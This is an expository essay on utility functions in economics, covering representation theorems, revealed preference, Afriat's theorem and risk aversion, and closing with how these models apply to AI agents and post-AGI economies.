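# Utility functions in economics and as models of superintelligent agents

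## What a utility function is and what it assumes about preferences

A utility function is an assignment of numbers to options such that a higher number goes with a preferred option. With such numbers in hand, "choose what you prefer" becomes "choose the option with the highest number", and an economist can study choice with the ordinary mathematics of maximisation. Economists describe shoppers, investors and firms in this way. Many writers on artificial intelligence have taken the model over to superintelligent agents, meaning artificial systems far more capable than people, and have supposed that such agents would fit it much better than people do. (An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses: a person, a company, a program.)

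A utility function can describe only some sets of preferences. Representation theorems establish which ones. Each is a proof that preferences obey certain axioms if and only if a function of a stated kind can describe them. In the best-known theorem, from the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found conditions under which an agent facing risky options chooses as though it were averaging the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

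### Numbering a ranking

Suppose an agent is choosing from four dishes: curry, pasta, soup and salad. Its preference relation, ≽, compares the dishes two at a time, and x ≽ y means that the agent considers x at least as good as y. The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. It is indifferent between them, written x ~ y, when both hold.

This relation is complete if, for any x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both), so the agent always prefers one of the two or is exactly indifferent. It is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z.

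If an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, its ranking can be turned into numbers by counting. Each dish gets the number of dishes on the menu, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If the agent puts curry first, pasta and soup level behind it, and salad last, then curry gets 4, pasta and soup get 3 each, and salad gets 1. The counts always match the ranking. When x ≽ y, transitivity makes x at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's count is at least as large as y's. When x ≻ y, x's count is strictly larger, because it includes x itself and y's count does not. These cases cover every pair, because completeness guarantees that x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

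Without transitivity, it can be impossible to assign numbers that match an agent's preferences. An agent that prefers curry to pasta, pasta to soup and soup to curry would need u(curry) > u(pasta) > u(soup) > u(curry), which is impossible. Completeness is needed too, because two numbers are always either equal or unequal, whereas an agent with incomplete preferences may prefer neither of two options without being indifferent between them. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, suggested a rough test for indifference: if an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a small bonus to either one will make the agent choose it. An agent with a preferential gap between pasta and soup can fail this test, because adding a free coffee to the pasta need not make the agent prefer it. Equal numbers for pasta and soup would wrongly represent this agent as indifferent,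 and unequal numbers would wrongly represent it as preferring one of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states that a utility function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the preference relation is complete and transitive.

The numbers 4, 3, 3 and 1 represent only the agent's ranking of the dishes. The numbers 1000, 2, 2 and −7 would do equally well, as would the result of applying any increasing function to the original four. Curry's 4 and salad's 1 therefore do not mean that the agent likes curry four times as much. Economists call this kind of utility function ordinal. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. Topaz has an 8 and talc a 1 because topaz scratches talc, not because topaz is eight times as hard.

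### Infinite sets of options

In economics the options are usually infinite in number, because a textbook consumer chooses quantities, which vary continuously. Completeness and transitivity still guarantee that a utility function exists if the options can be put in an endless list (a first, a second, a third and so on), but not if there are too many options to list this way.

The standard counterexample is an agent with lexicographic preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. Suppose the agent compares bundles of medicine and chocolate, always prefers the bundle with more medicine, and prefers more chocolate only when the amounts of medicine are equal. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function represents them. If some function u did, then for every quantity m of medicine it would give the bundle (m, 1) a higher number than the bundle (m,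 0), with an interval between the two numbers. Intervals for different quantities of medicine could not overlap, since more medicine beats any amount of chocolate, so each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But m can be any non-negative real number, and there are more of those than there are fractions, so u cannot exist.

The economist Gérard Debreu found the missing condition, continuity, in 1954. Preferences are continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, every bundle close enough to x is also preferred to every bundle close enough to y. The agent with the medicine violates this condition. It prefers (5, 1) to (5, 0), but any reduction in the first quantity of (5, 1), even to (4.99, 1), reverses the preference. Debreu proved that over ordinary spaces of commodity bundles, preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous always have a continuous utility function,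 though it is still only ordinal.

### From order to distance

An agent that knows what each option will bring needs only a ranking of the outcomes, but under risk a ranking is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The best outcome is to stay dry with free hands, the next is to stay dry but carry the umbrella, and the worst is to get wet. Suppose these outcomes are scored 10, 5 and 0. Taking the umbrella then yields 5 for certain, and leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so the walker should take it. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 on average, so the walker should leave it.

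Averaging utilities makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between them mean something, and an ordinal function gives those sizes no meaning. Early economists assumed that people's satisfactions had measurable sizes. Later economists objected that people can report preferring one thing to another but have no evident way to report by how much. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed getting around this objection by still asking only for preferences, but including preferences between gambles.

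Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass of either tea or milk, decided by a fair coin. If the person takes the coffee, that is some reason to put coffee further above milk than tea is above coffee. If the person takes the glass, the larger gap is between tea and coffee. No one has to introspect on how strong a liking is. Repeating the choice with other probabilities can determine coffee's exact position between milk and tea. Frank Ramsey had made a similar suggestion in 1926.

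### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025), a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem written for the proof-checking program Lean, defines lotteries over a finite set of outcomes X. A lottery p assigns each outcome x in X a probability p(x) that is at least zero, and these probabilities add up to one. A sure thing is a lottery that assigns probability one to a single outcome.

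Two lotteries p and q can be mixed. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that gives each outcome x the probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x). This is equivalent to playing p with probability α and q otherwise. With three outcomes, mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the proportion 60 to 40 produces (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). This definition assumes that the agent cares about the final probabilities and not about how many draws produce them. If an agent enjoys the suspense of a second draw, that suspense has to be counted as part of the outcome.

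The preference relation now ranks lotteries, and the axioms apply to all of them, including mixtures that nobody will ever offer the agent.

1. Completeness: for any lotteries p and q, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
2. Transitivity: for any p, q and r, if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are numbers α and β strictly between 0 and 1 such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.
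4. Independence: for any p, q and r, and any α greater than 0 and at most 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

Completeness and transitivity are the conditions from the menu, carried over to lotteries.

Continuity here concerns small changes in probability, whereas Debreu's condition of the same name concerned small changes in the goods. It means that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can never be outweighed. Let p be a gain of ten dollars, q the status quo and r death. An agent that satisfies continuity will accept some gamble that brings death with a tiny probability and ten dollars otherwise. Under the second half of the axiom, if p is wonderful and r is only slightly worse than q, the agent will still prefer q to a gamble that brings p with a small enough probability and r otherwise.

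The strict preferences in the axiom matter. Li's version assumes only p ≽ q ≽ r with p ≻ r, so q can be p itself. The axiom would then require some mixture of p with something worse to be preferred to p, which independence rules out. Only an agent indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy both axioms.

Independence requires that an agent's preference between two lotteries, p and q, stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third lottery, r. For example, an agent might have to choose p or q before a coin toss, knowing it will get its choice on heads and r on tails. Its choice makes no difference on tails, so under independence it chooses whichever of p and q it prefers.

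Experimenters have often found that people violate these axioms, especially independence. Philosophers have defended several of the axioms by arguing that an agent that violates them can be money-pumped, meaning that it would accept each trade in a series that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

The list of four axioms is the modern form. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's list has completeness, transitivity and continuity but no separate independence axiom. They wrote their axioms for abstract utilities and defined mixing as an operation on those utilities, so two equally good prizes were the same object in their notation. Exchanging one for the other inside a lottery could therefore make no difference, which is much of what independence requires.

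### The theorem and a sketch of its proof

The expected utility of a lottery p is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability:

EU(p) = Σ p(x)u(x)

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if EU(p) ≥ EU(q).

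Moreover, the preferences settle u completely apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

The proof builds the function by measuring outcomes against chances of getting the best one. Let b be the best outcome and w the worst; completeness and transitivity ensure that a finite set has both. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent between all outcomes, and any constant function represents its preferences. Otherwise, let u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0, and consider the lotteries that give b with chance α and w with chance 1 − α. Independence implies that the agent prefers a lottery with chance α to one with a smaller chance β, because the two differ only on a slice of probability of size α − β, where the first gives b and the second gives w.

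For any outcome x, as α rises from 0 to 1, the lottery goes from being no better than x to being no worse, so there is a crossing point. The lottery cannot be strictly better than x at that point, because by continuity it would still be better with a slightly higher chance of w, and the crossing would have come sooner. By the same reasoning, it cannot be strictly worse. By completeness, the agent must then be indifferent between the lottery and x, and u(x) is the value of α at that point.

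The last step is to replace each prize x in a lottery p with the gamble between b and w that the agent finds exactly as good. By independence, the agent is indifferent between the original lottery and the new one. The new lottery can only end in b or w, and the total chance of b is Σ p(x)u(x), which is the expected utility of p. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of b, it prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

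Conversely, an agent that always ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because the ordering of the real numbers is. The expected utility of αp + (1 − α)r is αEU(p) + (1 − α)EU(r). When this mixture is compared with αq + (1 − α)r, the r terms cancel, so the agent ranks the mixtures as it ranks p and q, as independence requires. Continuity holds because a small change in α changes a mixture's expected utility only slightly.

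### A worked example

If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The utility of B is then the probability p at which the agent finds a gamble that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, exactly as good as having B for certain. If p is 70%, then u(B) = 0.7.

This one answer also determines what the agent must prefer in some other choices. Suppose the agent can choose between a 40% chance of A and a 50% chance of B, with C otherwise in both cases. The first has expected utility 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 and the second has 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35, so an agent that obeys the axioms must prefer the first. We can reach the same conclusion without utilities. The agent considers B as good as a 70% chance of A, so a 50% chance of B is as good as a 50% chance of a 70% chance of A, which is a 35% chance of A. An agent that took the 50% chance of B would break at least one axiom.

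The example also shows that these utilities contain much more information than ordinal ones. Taking the square root of each utility keeps the outcomes in the same order, with 1 for A, about 0.84 for B and 0 for C. But the 50% chance of B then has an expected utility of about 0.42, which is more than the 0.40 for the 40% chance of A, so the prediction is wrong. Changing the unit and zero point doesn't affect the predictions. For example, multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 5 for A, 3.8 for B and 1 for C. The 40% chance of A then has an expected utility of 2.6 and the 50% chance of B has 2.4, so the prediction is the same as before.

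### What the numbers measure

Utility functions that allow only this last kind of change are called cardinal. If u represents an agent's preferences over lotteries, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Temperature scales are similar. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern drew on the history of temperature measurement. When people knew only that one body felt warmer than another, any increasing relabelling of temperatures would have worked. Thermometry later narrowed the choice to a zero and a unit. They thought mixing outcomes with stated probabilities could narrow the choice of utility function in the same way.

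On such a scale, B lies 70% of the way from C to A, whatever the unit. "A is twice as good as B" has no meaning, because moving the zero changes the ratio. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people may rank every lottery identically even though one loves the top prize and the other finds it only the least bad option. Adding their utilities, or asking which of them gains more from a prize, requires a further assumption about how to match the scales.

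The utility of a sum of money is what it is worth to a particular person, not the amount itself. Daniel Bernoulli noted in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but that a pauper would be unwise to do the same. The sums and probabilities are the same for both men, so the difference must come from how much the money is worth to each.

Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and other nineteenth-century utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. In present-day decision theory, "A has more utility than B for an agent" means only that the agent prefers A, for whatever reason. A parent who would die to save a child gives the child's survival more utility than their own, even without expecting any pleasure from the outcome. The agent doesn't have to feel anything, which is why the model can apply to a company or a program.

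Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that this notion is thin. They asked whether their axioms already assumed the averaging rule, and answered that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They had proved that such a thing exists for any preferences that obey a few plausible-looking conditions.

### Savage: probabilities from preferences

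The lotteries in this theorem have given probabilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern interpret as long-run frequencies. Most real choices have no given probabilities. Savage (1954) showed how to derive an agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. Suppose a person has two unbroken eggs, one brown and one white. They will get a dollar if the egg they name turns out to be good, and two fresh eggs in exchange for these whatever happens. If they name the brown egg, they consider it more likely to be good. In general, an agent considers event E more probable than event F if it would rather have a prize depend on E than on F.

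In Savage's theory the agent ranks acts, and an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must also obey the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of independence, which says that if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states don't affect which act the agent prefers. Further axioms require the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, to choose which of two events to bet on regardless of the size of the prize, and to prefer at least one outcome to another. Finally, for any strict preference between two acts, it must be possible to divide the states so finely that changing either act on a single piece doesn't overturn the preference. From these axioms Savage proved that there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, such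 that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of Σ P(s)u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. The agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, even an impossible one such as getting soaked by rain in dry weather.

### Computing utilities and being describable by them

None of these theorems describes how an agent makes decisions. An agent is usually called an expected utility maximiser if its choices can be described as if it computed expected utilities, however it actually makes those choices. This is easy to confuse with the claim that the agent does compute them, by assigning numbers to outcomes and probabilities, multiplying and adding them, and taking the option with the largest total.

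An agent can choose as an expected utility maximiser would without calculating expected utilities, and the reverse is also possible. A program might consist of a huge table that lists which lottery to take from each pair. If its choices obey the four axioms, the program is an expected utility maximiser, even though it never multiplies a probability by a utility. Another program might calculate expected utilities, but with estimates that change with the order in which it receives the options. It could then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and no utility function would describe those choices.

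Decision theorists mostly intend the weaker claim. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* treats maximising expected utility as a standard for judging the results of a decision procedure, and says rational agents "merely act as if" they maximise it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also granted that ordinary people do not measure their utilities and conduct their affairs somewhat hazily.

The weaker claim is still useful for prediction because, as the worked example showed, an agent's answer to one question about gambles can determine its answer to another it hasn't been asked yet. But the claim doesn't support conclusions about what is inside the agent. On the descriptive reading, "it chose A because A had more utility" doesn't explain the choice, since the higher number only records that the agent prefers A. If an agent computes utilities in order to choose, the number is part of what causes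 the choice, and an engineer could in principle find it and change it.

Some philosophers have argued that if an agent's preferences can be described as maximising expected utility, the agent really has the utilities and degrees of belief in that description. One difficulty is that other descriptions always fit the same preferences. For example, we can take any expected utility maximiser, assign it "degrees of belief" equal to the squares of its probabilities, and say that it takes their square roots before using them to weight utilities. This description fits every choice the agent makes, but its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. We therefore need a reason other than fit to prefer the first description. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, conclude that representation theorems can neither tell us what an agent's beliefs and utilities are nor justify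 the rule that it should maximise expected utility. A defender can reply that having certain utilities just means having the matching preferences, but must then explain why descriptions in those terms are more useful than the alternatives.

The word "preference" is similarly ambiguous. Many economists use it for a disposition to choose. On that reading completeness holds almost automatically, because an agent that must pick one of two options will pick one. Most philosophers use it for a judgement that one option is better, which may explain a choice but is distinct from it. On that reading completeness can fail. An agent may pick pasta over soup because the waiter is standing there, without judging either that the pasta is better or that the two are equally good.

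## How economists use utility functions

Economists mostly treat a preference as a disposition to choose, so for them a utility function is a compact description of choices that are consistent with one another. If a single function fits all of a household's purchases over a year, an economist can use it in place of the full record to forecast what the household will buy when a tax raises the price of petrol. The function is good if it forecasts well, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the minds of the household's members.

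By the 1930s, economists' theory of the consumer had replaced measurable satisfaction with rankings of options. Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he aimed in the 1938 article that introduced "revealed preference" to tell from a consumer's choices whether a price change had left that consumer better off.

### Choosing within a budget

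Suppose a consumer has 12 dollars to spend on rice at 1 dollar a kilo and beans at 2 dollars a kilo. They can afford any bundle (r, b) of r kilos of rice and b kilos of beans for which r + 2b is at most 12. If the function u(r, b) = r × b represents their preferences, the best affordable bundle is (6, 3), with a utility of 18. The bundles (8, 2) and (4, 4) also cost 12 dollars, but their utility is only 16. At (6, 3), extra spending on either good raises utility at a rate of 3 per dollar, so the consumer gains nothing by shifting money between them.

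A consumer with this function spends half their income on each good whatever the prices, so economists can predict that the consumer will buy (3, 6) if the two prices swap.

In practice, economists can observe prices and purchases but not the utility function, so they need to know whether any such function fits what they observe.

### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

If a consumer buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, economists say that x is revealed preferred to y. If y costs less, x is strictly revealed preferred to y, because the consumer could have bought y and had money left for something extra.

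This answers Samuelson's question in some cases. Suppose the prices are swapped for the consumer who bought (6, 3), so that bundle now costs 15 dollars. If their income has risen to 15 dollars and they buy something else, they are at least as well off as before, because they could have bought the old bundle. If their income is still 12 dollars, their purchases alone don't show whether they are better or worse off.

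The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to chains of purchases. If x¹ is revealed preferred to x², x² to x³, and so on up to xⁿ, then xⁿ must not be strictly revealed preferred to x¹. A consumer who maximises a utility function that rises with every good can't violate GARP, because x¹ would need a higher utility than itself.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). A function is concave if the utility of a weighted average of two bundles is never below the same weighted average of their utilities. Maximising a utility function of this kind therefore implies nothing about those purchases beyond GARP.

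The proof constructs the function. Suppose a consumer has 12 dollars to spend on each of two occasions, and buys (6, 3) at prices (1, 2) and then (3, 6) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle would have cost 15 dollars on the other occasion, so neither is revealed preferred to the other, and GARP holds. Let the utility of any bundle be the smaller of its costs at the two sets of prices. Then (6, 3) has a utility of 12. Every bundle the consumer could afford on the first occasion cost at most 12 dollars at the first prices, so none has a higher utility. The same is true of (3, 6) on the second occasion, so this function fits both purchases.

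With more purchases, the costs may need rescaling and shifting before they fit together. The general formula is

U(x) = the smallest, over all observations t, of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ),

where xᵗ is the bundle bought at prices pᵗ, and pᵗ·x is the cost of x at those prices. The numbers uᵗ and the positive numbers λᵗ must satisfy uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of observations s and t. A computer can search for such numbers by linear programming, and they exist exactly when GARP holds.

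A function that fits past purchases is rarely the only one that does. The original r × b also fits the two purchases in the example. If beans rise to 4 dollars while rice costs 1, r × b predicts that the consumer will spend 12 dollars on (6, 1.5), whereas Afriat's function predicts (12, 0).

Some predictions hold for every increasing function that fits the observed choices. Suppose both prices become 1 dollar and income falls to 9. The consumer must then buy between 3 and 6 kilos of each good. They won't buy (7, 2), for example. On the first occasion they spent 12 dollars on (6, 3) when (7, 2) would have cost 11, so they prefer (6, 3), and they can still afford it. To narrow the forecast to a single bundle, an economist has to assume more about the function's shape.

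### A violation and its size

An agent with an income of 10 might buy the bundle (0, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 0) at prices (2, 1). Each purchase uses its whole income, though the other bundle would have cost only 5 at the same prices. The agent has strictly revealed a preference for each bundle over the other, so no utility function that rises with both goods can fit its choices. It buys only the more expensive good each time, as someone might if they took a high price as a sign of quality.

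The restriction to functions that rise with the goods matters because a constant function fits these purchases and all others. An agent that is indifferent between all bundles may buy anything. Dziewulski and colleagues conclude that utility maximisation has no testable implications without a further assumption. The weakest assumption they use is local non-satiation, which means that near any bundle there is another that the agent prefers.

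GARP either holds or fails, but economists usually want to know how badly it fails. Afriat proposed measuring this with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). For a number e between 0 and 1, x counts as revealed preferred to y only if y cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent on x. The CCEI is the largest e at which GARP holds under this definition (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, each rejected bundle cost half of what the agent spent. At any e above 0.5, both comparisons are still strict, so GARP still fails. At 0.5 they become ties, which an indifferent agent could produce, so the CCEI is 0.5.

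Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, interprets one minus the index as the share of income that the agent may be wasting. In the example, the agent spent 10 on (0, 5) at the first prices, although a bundle that it elsewhere chose over (0, 5) cost only 5. Judging by its own choices, it could have done as well with half the money.

Real consumers come much closer to consistency, at least in the data Varian analysed. Long-term patients at a state hospital in New York earned tokens and spent them on cigarettes, candy, clothes and other items, while experimenters doubled or halved the prices of different groups of goods over seven weeks. Of the 38 patients, 29 satisfied GARP. Eight of the other nine had an index of at least 0.91, and the ninth had an index of 0.81.

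A high consistency index is good evidence of utility maximization only if the consumer could easily have made inconsistent choices at the prices they faced. If only income changes and prices stay fixed, a consumer who always spends everything can't violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), however erratic their tastes. They could never have afforded the bundle they bought with the larger income when they had the smaller one, so their choices can't reveal a preference for the smaller-budget bundle over it.

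The index can also equal 1 when GARP fails, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes such tests for language models. This happens when one comparison in the cycle is an exact tie in cost, because the slightest reduction in e removes that comparison and breaks the cycle. Such ties are extremely unlikely if prices are drawn at random. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the agent by exploiting its cycles. They are positive exactly when GARP fails, but a tiny change in a purchase can make them jump.

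### The "as if" defence

One objection to expected utility theory is that few people calculate expected utilities before buying insurance. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage answered it in 1948, in a passage that Starmer (2004) quotes at length in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*. They agreed that it would be unrealistic to imagine gamblers consulting a "wiggly utility curve", but they claimed only that, in a certain class of decisions, "individuals behave as if they calculated and compared expected utilities". For them, the only test of this hypothesis was whether it predicted those decisions accurately enough, regardless of whether people said they made such calculations or psychologists could find any sign of them.

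Friedman's best-known illustration, from 1953, is an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the complicated formulas that govern the balls. Friedman was confident in the hypothesis because he thought that someone who couldn't reach essentially the same result would not be an expert. A critic in Evonomics objects that this is circular and that we learn nothing about billiard players from it.

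The critic is right that the formulas don't explain how the billiard player makes his shots. They can still predict where the ball will go, which is all Friedman wanted from them. But those predictions may fail when conditions change. A player who relies on habit and one who solves the equations may make the same shots on a familiar table, but on slower cloth the first may miss while the second adjusts. Someone who knows only that both play "as if" they calculate can't tell which one will adjust. Friedman and Savage limited their claim to a class of decisions, and evidence from within that class doesn't show whether the claim holds for other decisions.

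Many behavioural economists reject the defence and want models that identify the mental processes behind a choice, but the standard theory is still widely used. The economist Daniel McFadden calls the theory of consumer choice "empirically successful" and the foundation of most economic policy, though he adds that evidence from psychology and neurology now challenges it.

### Risk aversion as curvature

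Under risk, the shape of the utility function determines which gambles an agent accepts. Suppose an agent has a wealth of 100 and its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth. Someone offers it a fair coin toss that adds 50 on heads and takes away 40 on tails. On average the toss adds 5. Its expected utility is

½ log 150 + ½ log 60 ≈ 4.553,

which is less than log 100 ≈ 4.605, so the agent refuses.

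The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent considers as good as the gamble. Here it is √(150 × 60), or about 94.9, because the logarithm of that number equals the gamble's expected utility. The agent's average wealth after the toss would be 105, so the risk lowers the gamble's value to the agent by about 10.1. Having to take the toss would be as bad for the agent as losing about 5.1 for certain.

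The agent refuses because the logarithm flattens as wealth grows. Moving from 100 up to 150 adds 0.405 to its utility, while moving down to 60 removes 0.511. Any concave function of money flattens to some degree, so an agent that has one never prefers a gamble to receiving the gamble's average value for certain. Economists call such an agent risk-averse. An agent with a straight-line function is risk-neutral and considers only the average, while one whose function gets steeper is risk-seeking.

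Economists usually measure curvature by −u″(w)/u′(w), the rate at which the slope falls at wealth w, divided by the slope itself. This measure doesn't depend on the zero or unit chosen for utility. For the logarithm it equals 1/w, so a richer agent is less averse to a gamble of a given size. With a wealth of 1,000, the same agent would accept the same coin toss, because its certainty equivalent would be about 1,004.

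Concavity alone can't explain how people choose under risk, because many of them gamble at unfavourable odds. Friedman and Savage reported that Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist around 1900, was so sure that each extra pound brings less satisfaction that he gave up utility maximisation as an account of risky choice. They kept utility maximisation but proposed a curve that is concave over some ranges of wealth and convex over others, so the same person can insure a house and buy a lottery ticket. The curve fits the facts they listed, but they chose its shape to fit those facts.

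### What economists add to the axioms

An agent can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms whether it avoids risk, seeks risk, or cares about nothing that money can buy. Economists therefore add further assumptions to predict behavior.

Economists need to assume monotonicity, meaning that more of a good is better, to infer a preference from a purchase. The assumption is plausible for money and for most things people buy, but an agent's tastes can be consistent without satisfying it.

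Assuming that a utility function is concave adds no restriction when the data are a finite record of purchases at fixed prices. Afriat's theorem implies that if any increasing function fits such a record, a concave one does too. The assumption does restrict choices between gambles for money, because an agent with an increasing, concave utility function would never pay to take a fair bet.

For choices over time, economists usually assume that the agent weights the utility of each period by a discount factor that shrinks at a constant rate, then adds up the results. Suppose the factor shrinks by 10 percent a year and, for simplicity, that utility equals money. The agent then prefers 100 dollars now to 110 in a year, which is worth only 99 to it now. It also prefers 100 dollars in ten years to 110 in eleven, since both values shrink in the same proportion. Someone who takes the 100 dollars now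 but would wait the extra year for 110 when both dates are far away violates constant discounting, but not necessarily any of the four axioms.

Finally, economists assume that tastes stay the same while they collect the data. The agent that bought (0, 5) and then (5, 0) may have changed its tastes between the two shopping trips. If economists could explain every cycle by a change in tastes, GARP would rule out nothing. Assuming stable tastes is reasonable for a family's groceries over a few weeks, but less so over a lifetime.

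### Describing choices and correcting them

Economists can also use the model normatively, as a standard for what agents ought to do rather than a description of what they do. An inconsistent purchase is evidence against the descriptive theory, but on the normative reading it is a mistake the agent should correct.

Savage's interest was mainly normative. He wanted logical tools for deciding between courses of action, and he granted only that his theory might also serve as a "crude and shallow empirical theory" in suitable domains. When he found that his first answers to two questions about gambles, devised by Maurice Allais, violated the independence axiom, he kept the axiom and changed one of his answers.

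In 1952 Friedman and Savage tried to connect the two uses. They argued that people find the axioms appealing and wouldn't deliberately violate them, which is some reason to expect that people mostly obey them. Starmer replies that people can accept a principle without acting on it, so the claim that they act on it needs separate evidence.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. They told one group that programme A would save 200 people, while programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose A. They told another group that under programme C 400 people would die, while under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C has the same outcome as A, and D the same as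 B. Few people would defend letting the wording decide, but university staff and practising doctors answered in much the same way.

Starmer also finds that the normative standard influences descriptive work where it shouldn't. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, a rival to expected utility, predicts that people sometimes have cyclical preferences of a particular kind. One prominent economist called this an "undesirable result". Starmer tested the prediction and found strong evidence that people have such cycles. Economists may have good reasons to keep transitivity, which rules out these cycles, in their models, but its reasonableness is not evidence that people obey it.

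### From homo economicus to machina economicus

Computer scientists build their agents, so unlike economists they could try to make them meet the standard set by the normative theory. The 1995 paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* notes that economists had used the ideal of a perfect expected utility maximiser for forecasting and for designing markets. It also repeats an objection from Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and computer science, that real economic agents have limited time and limited powers of deliberation. Machines have these limits too, although theirs may be much higher.

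Twenty years later, Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, described the aim of AI research as building a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They called the synthetic version *machina economicus*. They expected AI systems to respect the idealised assumptions of rationality better than people do, so economists' normative theories might apply more closely to machines than to the people they were written for. If so, designers of an economy of machines could use trading rules and incentives quite different from those that suit human traders.

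AI developers have since come to rely on training, so they can't be sure what a system is optimising. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) accept that AI systems are optimisers and so naturally fit the standard economic model. But they compare the developers' problem to an incomplete contract, in which an employer can't write down in advance everything the employee should do.

When AI agents shop on people's behalf, an agent that misjudges its owner's tastes buys the wrong bundle of goods, as if the owner had made a mistake. If there are many buyers, and the errors are independent and average out to zero, prices will still reflect what people want. If the agents share a bias towards one marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices may no longer do so.

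Stable tastes are also harder to assume for machines because, as Hadfield and Koh note, an owner can in principle choose an agent's preferences. A bargainer often does better by sending a delegate who is less desperate for a deal, but if both sides do this, they may destroy the gains they were bargaining over. An agent might even change its own preferences so that its future self would better achieve its present aims.

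Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, drops the assumption of fixed preferences and asks what happens to the second welfare theorem, a central result of welfare economics. An allocation of goods is Pareto-efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. According to the classical theorem, a government can reach any such allocation under certain conditions by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. One condition is that preferences are convex, which roughly means that agents like mixtures at least as much as extremes.

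The consumer with the function r × b shows why fixed preferences matter. Suppose a government wants this consumer to end up with 6 kilos of rice and 3 of beans. If rice costs 1 dollar a kilo and beans cost 2, a budget of 12 dollars achieves this, because every bundle the consumer prefers costs more. But if something changes the consumer's function to r × b² after the government has handed out the money, the consumer spends two thirds of the budget on beans and buys 4 kilos of each good. The government's prices and transfers then no longer lead to the allocation it chose.

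Perrier considers superintelligent agents that may have several preference relations, with the context determining which one governs a choice. Each relation is complete and transitive, but no single one fits all the agent's choices. A theorist can restore a single ranking by making the context part of each option. Perrier argues that this doesn't help a government if someone can manipulate the context, because the government still needs a stable rule for deciding which preferences count.

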